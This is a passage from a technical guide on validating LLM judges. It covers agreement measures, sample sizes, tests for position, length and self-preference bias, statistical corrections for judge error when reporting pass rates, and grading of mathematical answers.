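One of the datasets, a set of images, had known correct labels, so the test could be checked against them. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. The test is uninformative when people hardly agree. In simulations, even random labels could pass when alpha among the human raters was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

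*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also replaces a human rater with a judge, but it tests whether agreement stays about the same, so a judge fails if it either raises or lowers agreement too much. This test is reasonable for studying how opinions vary, but poor for choosing an accurate grader.

### How many responses are enough

For a raw agreement of p on n independent responses, the standard error is

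√[p(1 − p)/n].

At 85% agreement on 200 responses, the standard error of the agreement rate is √(0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.025, or about 2.5 points. The 95% interval is roughly 80% to 90%, and halving its width would take 800 responses. The specificity estimate is less precise because it uses only the bad responses. If 20 of the 200 are bad and the judge catches 16 of them, its specificity is 80% with a standard error of 9 points.

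To compare two judges on the same responses, the designer should look at the responses where only one judge matches the label. Suppose that, out of 200 responses, only the second judge is right on 16 and only the first is right on 10. The second judge leads by 3 percentage points, but the standard error of that lead is 2.5 points, so this test isn't enough to tell which judge is better.

Confidence intervals for kappa, QWK, alpha and tau have no equally simple formula, so analysts usually use the bootstrap. They draw 200 responses at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

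Resampling verdicts one at a time understates the standard error when the verdicts come in groups. For example, 200 rubric verdicts may come from only 40 responses with five items each, and a judge that misreads a response will probably get several of its items wrong. If errors on the same response have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for a panel of judges shows that the 200 verdicts are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.7 points.

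The remedy is to resample whole groups of verdicts. Huang and colleagues had 892 yes/no checks on 135 submissions, and they resampled the submissions, keeping each one's checks together. Kowalska and colleagues point out the same problem with two eyes from one dog. Verdicts should be grouped by what they share, which is the response for a rubric, the question when several systems answer the same one, and the student when one student wrote several essays.

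## Testing a judge for inconsistency and bias

A judge can agree with people fairly often and still favour whichever response comes first, or the responses of one company's models. An overall agreement figure doesn't reveal such faults, so the designer has to test for each one. Most tests change something that should not affect the verdict and count how often the verdict changes.

| Possible fault | Test | What to measure |
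|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Run the same prompt on the same responses again | Share of verdicts that change |
| Position bias | Swap the two responses | Share of verdicts that change, and how often the first response wins |
| Length bias | Lengthen a response without improving it | How often the longer version wins, or how much its score rises |
| Self-preference | Compare verdicts on the judge's own family with human verdicts | Extra wins for the family at equal quality |
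| Sensitivity to wording | Reword the prompt but keep the criteria | Share of verdicts that change |
| Dependence on the model | Give the same responses to a new judge | Share of verdicts that change, and agreement with the reference labels |

The repeat run should come first, because some verdicts change by chance, and these changes will also show up in the other tests. If 8% of verdicts change on a repeat run and 10% change when the responses swap places, position has little effect.

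### Repeating the run

LLMs choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, a model should choose the most likely word every time, though small variations in the provider's computing can still change the output.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran their three judges with random sampling and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each judge agreed with itself over three runs. They also compared the judges' verdicts with human labels of whether each summary was consistent with its article. The accuracy figures in the table are balanced accuracy against those labels.

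| Judge | Self-agreement, summaries | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Accuracy, average single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote over three runs was slightly more accurate than a single run. They also conclude that turning off sampling makes a judge less accurate, but accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

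*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how many runs it takes to get a stable verdict. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 questions. Both answers were usually good, which made this a hard test. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question. The rate was only 4–6% for the median question, but more than 20% for eight of the 29.

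A single run matched the judge's 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. The table shows how many runs it took to do better.

| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| The 14 steadiest | 1 | 3 |
| The other 15 | 15 | More than 50 |

The order of the two answers was random on each run, so these figures mix position bias with random inconsistency. They also measure agreement with each judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. Both judges are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact numbers may not apply to current judges.

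Some questions need many runs because the judge's verdict on them varies more. If a judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, a majority of three runs will give that verdict 97% of the time. If it gives its usual verdict only 60% of the time, a majority will give that verdict 65% of the time with three runs and 75% with eleven. A sensible policy is to run every comparison three times, add runs where the verdicts are split, and record a tie if they stay split. When the aim is to rank whole systems, it is usually better to use extra calls on new questions.

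Running a judge repeatedly makes its verdict steadier but not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* had the small model Qwen3-1.7B vote on 419 pairs from LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The errors of its repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so by the formula for panels, five votes were equivalent to little more than one independent vote.

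### Swapping the order

A swap test measures flip rate and position bias. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the responses swap places. Position bias is how far the win rate of the response shown first is from 50%.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same response both times on 80 pairs, whichever comes first on 14, and whichever comes second on 6. The flip rate is 20%. The first response wins 80 + 28 = 108 of the 200 comparisons, or 54%, so the position bias is 0.04. If the 20 unstable pairs had split evenly, the position bias would have been zero, but the flip rate would still have been 20%. A low position bias therefore doesn't mean that single verdicts are unaffected by order.

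The test is hardest when the responses are close in quality. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 24%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four older families of open models. When the order was swapped, 55.4% of verdicts reversed overall, and 78.8% did for the Gemma judge. Random guessing would reverse only half, so the judges must have been following position.

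The usual remedy is to run both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes the advantage an answer gets from its position, but it discards information. With a flip rate like Gemma's, only about a fifth of the comparisons would have a winner.

The designer can also check pairwise verdicts for circular preferences, which prevent a consistent ranking. SAGE, a set of tests by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), includes this check and, like the swap test, needs no human labels.

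### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest set of these tests. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, ranging from Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The judges compared responses from three sources:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons and human preferences as labels
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs labeled for correctness
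- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response

Norman and colleagues ran all the judges at temperature 0 and turned off or limited reasoning in most of the models that reason by default, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The results may not describe how these models judge at their normal settings. The researchers had predicted that those three would all have a position bias below 0.05, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Because reasoning was off or limited, this result is little evidence about whether reasoning reduces the bias.

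Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A bias of 0.192 means one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, so models from the same company could differ greatly. GPT-5.4-mini had a low position bias, 0.013, but a flip rate of 13.7%.

Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the judges compared, but it also had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 across repeat runs. It gave almost the same verdicts every time, even though many of them depended on the order of the responses. A designer who chose a judge by repeating the runs alone would therefore have picked this one.

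Judges' results on one benchmark did not reliably predict their results on another. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, although the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench as its kappa dropped from 0.465 to 0.283. Its fifth place meant little because the kappas of all 21 judges on MT-Bench were close together, between 0.376 and 0.511. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, so its twentieth place reflects a real weakness in recognising correct answers.

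From these results, Norman and colleagues derive a five-step protocol for testing a judge before use.

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Measure test-retest reliability over at least three runs at temperature 0, with caching off so that the system can't return a stored verdict.
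4. Use at least two benchmarks, one that records preferences and one that records correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol is a good minimum, but its limit on position bias is lenient. A judge with a bias of 0.09 passes even though it picks one position 59% of the time. The designer should also report the flip rate, and do the repeat runs at the same temperature the judge will use in practice.

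### The gap between raw agreement and kappa

Norman and colleagues' main claim is that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges perform. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 but a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie).

Chance agreement of one third can't explain the gap between a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, because it would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77. Chance agreement would have to be 0.69 to give a kappa of 0.511.

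The raw agreement and kappa figures probably cover different comparisons. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human raters judged to be ties, while kappa probably includes them. The original MT-Bench results support this explanation. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them, and 66% agreement with a one-third chance level gives a kappa of 0.49. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, Gemini had a raw agreement of 0.956 and a kappa of 0.898, close to the 0.91 expected if chance agreement is one half.

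Chance correction therefore explains about 8 of Gemini's 34 points on MT-Bench, and how ties are handled probably explains most of the rest. Reporting kappa is still a good idea, but both figures should cover the same comparisons.

### Lengthening a response

To test for length bias, the designer lengthens a response without adding content, for example by restating points it has already made. A person should check that the longer version is no better. In pairwise judging, the judge then compares the two versions in both orders and should never prefer the longer one. In pointwise judging, the longer version should not score higher than the original.

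Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. All three had correctly called identical answers a tie, so the easier test of comparing identical answers would not have revealed the fault.

Newer results differ on how much length still matters. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdicts, with a correlation of at most 0.010 for any judge. But they used existing differences in length, which also reflect quality, rather than lengthening responses themselves. If the longer answers in a collection are often worse, a judge that favors longer answers can still show no correlation.

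*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added a fixed, harmless piece of text as padding. Its measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models. Length bias has fallen in stronger judges, but the designer still needs a padding test.

Other superficial text can also sway a judge, such as the assertive and flattering rewrites in Tripathi and colleagues' study. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that judges often change their verdicts when challenged. If the people who submit responses benefit from a high grade, someone should read a sample of the top-scoring responses to check that they deserve their scores.

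### Telling self-preference from quality

A judge that often picks responses from its own model family may be biased, or that family may write better responses. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models.

The best-known early study of self-preference is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). Using news summaries, it found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Later researchers questioned whether such results accounted for differences in quality between the texts.

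The simplest control is to compare the judge with people. If people prefer a model family's responses 60% of the time and a judge from that family prefers them 70% of the time, the 10-point gap needs explaining. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human ratings this way but warns that other differences in taste can distort the result. For instance, if a judge likes long responses more than people do but writes short ones itself, its length bias can cancel out its bias toward its own responses.

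Questions with known answers give a stricter control, because quality can't justify a vote for a wrong answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that much of strong models' self-preference was legitimate because their answers were better. However, strong models favoured their own wrong answers more than weaker models favoured theirs.

Even a judge that votes for its own wrong answer may not be showing self-preference, because a judge that couldn't solve the question may pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in three steps.

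1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own.
2. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the rival's, and measure again.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. What remains is the preference for the judge's own work.

Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own worse answers to open-ended questions 39.1% of the time. It voted for other models' worse answers only 6.8 points less often, so most of the apparent bias was poor judging. Over 37,448 comparisons, controlling for poor judging removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. It also reversed the result on news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' worse summaries.

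Some self-preference remained. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points. The control is also imperfect because two wrong answers may not be equally bad. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges prefer responses from their own model family, rather than just their own responses. One judge from each of four families compared responses from all four, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. The table shows two measures of this preference. The first is how much more support a judge gave its own family than the other families. The second is how much more support a family got from its own judge than from the other judges.

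| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Own family minus other families, same judge | Own judge minus other judges, same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% | 16 points | 8 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% | 6 points | 8 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% | 6 points | 3 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% | 0 points | 8 points |

The second measure holds the responses constant, and it shows Qwen and Yi favouring their own families by about the same amount. Its figures slightly overstate each judge's own bias, because the other judges were also favouring their own families. The first measure makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair because the panel as a whole rated Qwen's responses the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

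The preference did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human verdicts, though their two human raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48). Part of the preference may come from familiarity, since judges could more easily predict text from their own model family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200. All ten models then scored the sets on a seven-point scale. GPT-5.5 scored its own sets 0.86 points higher than the others. After adjusting for set quality and judge severity, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that barely distinguished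 between sets.

Who had really chosen the set made almost no difference to the score. This doesn't contradict the family study, because a judge can't favour a familiar style when there is no text to read. The label did have a clear effect, with an average score of about 4.9 when the prompt described a set as the judge's own and about 4.5 when it credited another language model.

The designer should therefore remove all model names from the judge's input. Specific criteria may also reduce self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found relatively little of it on rubric items about following instructions, which are easier to verify. The comparison with human verdicts should cover every model family, not just the judge's own, because GPT-6 Luna strongly favored Anthropic's systems in Han and Kim's study.

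### Rewording the prompt

A wording test needs two or three prompts that state the same criteria in different words. The designer runs each prompt on the same responses, then compares how much the judgments vary between prompts with how much they vary between repeat runs of a single prompt.

Yagubyan tested two judges on ten questions, running each judge 20 times per question with each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed between prompts in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of those verdicts might have changed even with the same prompt, because the answers were close and even a majority of 20 runs can be unstable. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording. The result is still a good reason to test a judge with different prompts, though it doesn't give a good estimate of how much wording matters.

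If the conclusion changes with the wording of the judge's prompt, the criteria may be too vague, and the designer should revise them instead of just picking the prompt that best fits the test labels.

### Replacing the judge model

A newer judge can change the scores even when the responses stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, from July 2026, tested two kinds of upgrade on four datasets, moving to larger models (from Qwen3-1.7B to 4B, 14B and 32B) and to newer releases (from MiniMax M2 to M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7).

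No judge was best on every dataset. Among the Qwen3 models, only the first increase in size brought a clear gain, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, another set of pairwise comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model was no better than the smallest. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before it, and M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two responses swapped places, the highest rate of the four releases.

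Two equally accurate judges aren't necessarily interchangeable. If each is right on 80% of two-way choices but they make different mistakes, they can disagree on up to 40% of the choices. Their errors may also favour different systems, which would change the ranking.

Before switching judges, the designer should run both the old and new judges on a fixed set of responses with reference labels. The set should include responses from every system under comparison, so that any shift in favour of one of them is visible. Scores from the two judges shouldn't appear in the same comparison unless the new judge has regraded the old responses. Rerunning the fixed set occasionally is worthwhile even without a planned switch, because providers sometimes update a model without announcing it.

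## Reporting results when the judge makes errors

A judge's pass rate usually differs from the share of responses that are good, because the judge fails some good responses and passes some bad ones. With a few hundred human labels, an analyst can estimate this difference and correct for it. The correction adjusts the pass rate for the whole set but doesn't identify which responses the judge got wrong.

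### How errors distort a pass rate

The responses a judge passes are the good ones it recognises plus the bad ones it misses. In terms of sensitivity (the share of good responses it passes) and specificity (the share of bad ones it fails),

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured both properties in *Beyond Consensus*. They asked each of 14 LLMs to comment on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, to help the students fix them. Each model then judged the comments from all 14 as valid or invalid. Human experts had labeled the comments from six of the models, and labeling five of those sets took about 200 hours.

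Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every judge. Raw agreement hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments (its specificity) and passed 83.8% of the valid ones (its sensitivity). Jain and colleagues present this as a poor trade-off, but by the formula in the section on agreement, Gemini would preserve 37% of a true difference between two systems, compared with 21% for a judge that passes 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones.

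The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but their rates make a useful example. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% grades a system that is right 60% of the time. Out of 100 responses, it passes on average 57.6 of the 60 correct ones and 30 of the 40 incorrect ones, so the system appears to be right 87.6% of the time. A system that is right 30% of the time would score 81.3%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 93.9%.

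The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)],

which is about 95% for this judge. The six labeled models in the study were right 86.5–95.4% of the time, so a judge could estimate their pass rates fairly well while missing most of their mistakes. A check of the pass rate on strong systems therefore says little about how the judge will do on weak ones.

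This also applies to the panel that worked best in the study, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges did. After the researchers repaired many unreadable verdicts, its largest error on any of the six models was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. The panel's sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity only 30.9%, so its errors cancel when the true rate is about 94%. At the same error rates, it would score a system that is right 60% of the time at 85%.

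### Solving for the true rate

The first formula can be rearranged as

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126/0.21 = 60%. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and gives a confidence interval.

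Dividing by 0.21 also multiplies the sampling error by 4.8. With 1,000 judged responses, the standard error is 1.0 percentage points for the observed rate and 5.0 for the corrected rate. Even the 5.0 figure assumes that the analyst knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. If the specificity were 30%, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of 68%, and if it were 20%, the true rate would be 47.5%.

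The analyst has to estimate both properties from labeled responses, which adds two terms to the standard error. Let p be the observed rate on n judged responses and θ the corrected rate. If the labeled set has g good responses and b bad ones, the standard error is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/g + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/b] / (sens + spec − 1).

With 200 labeled responses, 120 good and 80 bad, the standard error in the example rises to 11.7 points. The pass rate estimated from the 200 human labels alone has a standard error of only 3.5 points, so the analyst would do better to ignore the judge.

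Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting the judge's verdicts gives a more precise estimate than using the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% by their formula, even with unlimited judge verdicts. At 90% each, the correction helps only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

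### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't divide by anything. It takes the judge's average on a large set of responses and adds the average difference between human and judge on a small labeled set:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the labeled set).

Suppose the judge passes 78% of 2,000 responses. On another 200 responses, drawn at random from the same source, it passes 80% and a human rater passes 71%. The estimated human pass rate is 78 + (71 − 80) = 69%.

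For the standard error, suppose the judge and the human disagree on 15% of the labeled responses. Each difference is 1, 0 or −1, with an average of −0.09, so the variance of the differences is 0.15 − 0.09² = 0.142. The standard error is

√[0.78 × 0.22/2,000 + 0.142/200] = 0.028,

or 2.8 points, compared with 3.2 points from the 200 human labels alone. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the labeled set, so running the judge on more responses would hardly help.

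A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge a weight w:

estimate = human rate + w × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labeled set).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge's verdicts out of the estimate. The best weight depends on how closely those verdicts follow the human labels. Here it is about 0.64. The table shows the results of every method on the same example, in which the judge has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 59%.

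| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 78% | 0.9 points, plus an unknown bias |
| Human labels alone | 71% | 3.2 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 67% | 4.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 69% | 2.8 points |
| Tuned version | 70% | 2.6 points |

The uncorrected judge's estimate has the smallest standard error but is the least accurate, so an error bar calculated only from the judge's verdicts is misleading.

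Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction by sensitivity and specificity for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. For yes/no verdicts, the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 76–96 percentage points wide for the correction, 35–44 for the original prediction-powered method and 27–30 for the tuned one. Applied to those 41–49 human votes alone, the ordinary formula for a proportion gives intervals about 24–26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added nothing useful.

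Lee and colleagues accept that their correction can be less precise, but they point out that it works when the share of good responses differs between the labeled set and the responses under test, whereas prediction-powered inference fails. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and 80% of the responses under test are good. The judge passes 78% of them. In an older labeled set where only half of the responses are good, the judge passes 60% and the human passes 50%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this 10-point difference from 78% and gives 68%, which is 12 points too low. The correction by sensitivity and specificity gives the right answer, (0.78 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 80%.

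The choice therefore depends on where the labels come from. If people can label a random sample of the responses under test, the tuned method is the better default. If the labels come from an older set, or a set that deliberately includes many bad responses, the analyst has to use the correction by sensitivity and specificity and assume that the judge's error rates haven't changed. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so they estimate the pass rate those raters would have given.

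Prediction-powered inference works the same way for average grades. The other correction needs a table of how often the judge gives each grade to responses that deserve each grade, which means estimating 30 error rates if there are six grades.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much human labeling a judge can save, even with the best possible correction. They found that a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

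1 / (1 − r²),

where r is the Pearson correlation between the judge's yes/no verdicts and the human labels. In the example with 200 labels, r² is 0.38, so the limit is 1.6. However many responses the judge grades, the 200 labels can never be worth more than about 323.

Their main result is that r² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, so such a judge can at most double the effective number of labels. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge also grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. In the best case, the judge fails all ten bad answers and ten good ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, r² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. In the worst case, the judge passes every answer. Its verdicts are still right 90% of the time, but they save no labels because they contain no information.

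The result rests on four assumptions:

- The verdicts and labels are yes or no.
- The labeled responses are a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts and labels, without looking at what kind of question each one belongs to.
- The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers.

The last assumption is the most likely to fail, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a correct reference answer. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could be as useful as having up to four times as many labels. Judges can also report a probability instead of a yes or no. In a test on multiple-choice questions, this helped Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceed a factor of two when judging a model five points less accurate. With yes/no verdicts on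 the same questions, the gain was often far below two, and it stayed below two except when the best models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Splitting the questions into groups before sampling rarely produced a larger saving.

Chen and colleagues' proof supports the limit, since it identifies the same tuned method as the most precise. Dorner and colleagues allow the judge's bias to differ for every model, so each new model needs new labels. A project can get around the limit by assuming instead that the judge's error rates are the same for all models. If they are, the project can reuse labels from old models and may need none for a new model.

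Jain and colleagues tried this with a regression that estimates the accuracy of 14 models and the error rates of 14 judges together. It fits these 42 unknowns to the 196 observed pass rates and uses the human labels to constrain the estimates. With no labeled models, the largest error averaged 15.8 points. With five labeled models, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only six models on one task, and five of the six had nearly the same accuracy. The method might do much worse on a model that makes unusual mistakes.

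### Comparing two systems

Correcting two systems' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity is especially risky when comparing them, because the correction only divides the observed difference by Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). For any judge better than chance, this enlarges the difference but never changes its sign, so it can't fix a comparison in which the judge scored the worse system higher.

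Suppose system A is right 70% of the time and system B 65%. The judge passes 90% of good responses from both, but it catches 80% of A's bad responses and only 60% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more convincing. It therefore passes 69% of A's responses and 72.5% of B's. If the analyst corrects both pass rates with the error rates measured on A, B's apparent lead grows from 3.5 to 5 points. With labels for both systems' responses, the analyst could measure separate error rates and recover the true figures of 70% and 65%.

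*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so the true difference between them was known. Mistral Large was the judge. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
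| **True difference** | **+0.3** | **+4.8** |
| Judge alone | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the judge favoured Qwen, and the shared correction made this error much larger. With separate labels for each system, the result was no longer confidently wrong. Only the tuned method correctly identified Gemma as better, but its interval did not contain the true difference. Gemma 4 31B also favoured Qwen when it was the judge, although it is a newer relative of the Gemma system being compared.

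In biology, the labels clearly showed that the judge performed differently on the two systems. Youden's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where the judge was barely better than chance. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. If the interval excludes zero, that is a strong reason not to share labels between the systems. Sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero, as it did in mathematics, where the shared correction still produced a difference that didn't exist.

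Error rates can also vary with the length or topic of a response. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the results for short and long responses separately and then combining them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of responses. Each extra group needs enough labels of its own.

For most comparisons, it is best to have both systems answer the same questions and to label both answers for a random sample of those questions. The analyst can then apply prediction-powered inference directly to the difference between the two scores on each question.

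### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for corrected results. Combined with the earlier steps, it gives the following list.

1. **Judge:** the exact model version, the date, the settings, the number of runs and the rule for combining them.
2. **Prompt:** the full text, any reference answers, and the treatment of ties and unreadable verdicts.
3. **Labels:** who supplied them, how many people labeled each response, how well those people agreed, how the responses were sampled, and whether anyone used the labels to adjust the prompt.
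4. **Agreement:** the table of judge verdicts against labels, with sensitivity, specificity and their intervals, separately for each system.
5. **Estimate:** the judge's raw pass rate next to the corrected one, and the name of the correction.
6. **Interval:** its width and the sources of uncertainty it covers, which should include the labeled set as well as the judged responses.
7. **Comparison:** the difference between the systems with its own interval, and whether the labels came from both.

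If the judge is poor, or its error rates differ between systems, the report should make a weaker claim. Trying several corrections and keeping the most favourable one would bias the results that the corrections are meant to make more accurate.

For the example with 2,000 responses, the main result could read: "The judge passed 78% of 2,000 responses. In a random sample of 200 with human labels, it passed 136 of the 142 good responses and failed 34 of the 58 bad ones. The pass rate corrected by tuned prediction-powered inference is 70% (95% interval 65–75%)."

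## Grading final answers and proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians agree much more often about final answers than about proofs. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), several mathematicians graded the same model-written solutions to 18 research-level problems. Pairs of raters agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic.

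An LLM judge grading a final answer mostly has to recognise when two expressions mean the same thing, while one grading a proof has to find a flaw that may be well hidden in the argument. Schmitt and colleagues describe a typical flaw as a single false simplification that the model writing the proof confidently presents as a well-known result.

### Matching an answer to the key

A symbolic checker reads both answers as mathematics, subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the result to zero. It can therefore accept x² + 2x + 1 when the reference answer is (x + 1)², whereas a program that compares characters would reject it. It still fails on an answer it can't read, for example because the model used words or left out a bracket. Luong and colleagues note that FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, avoids this by accepting only numbers and objects that the algebra library SymPy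 can represent. This makes checking easier but limits the kinds of questions that can be included.

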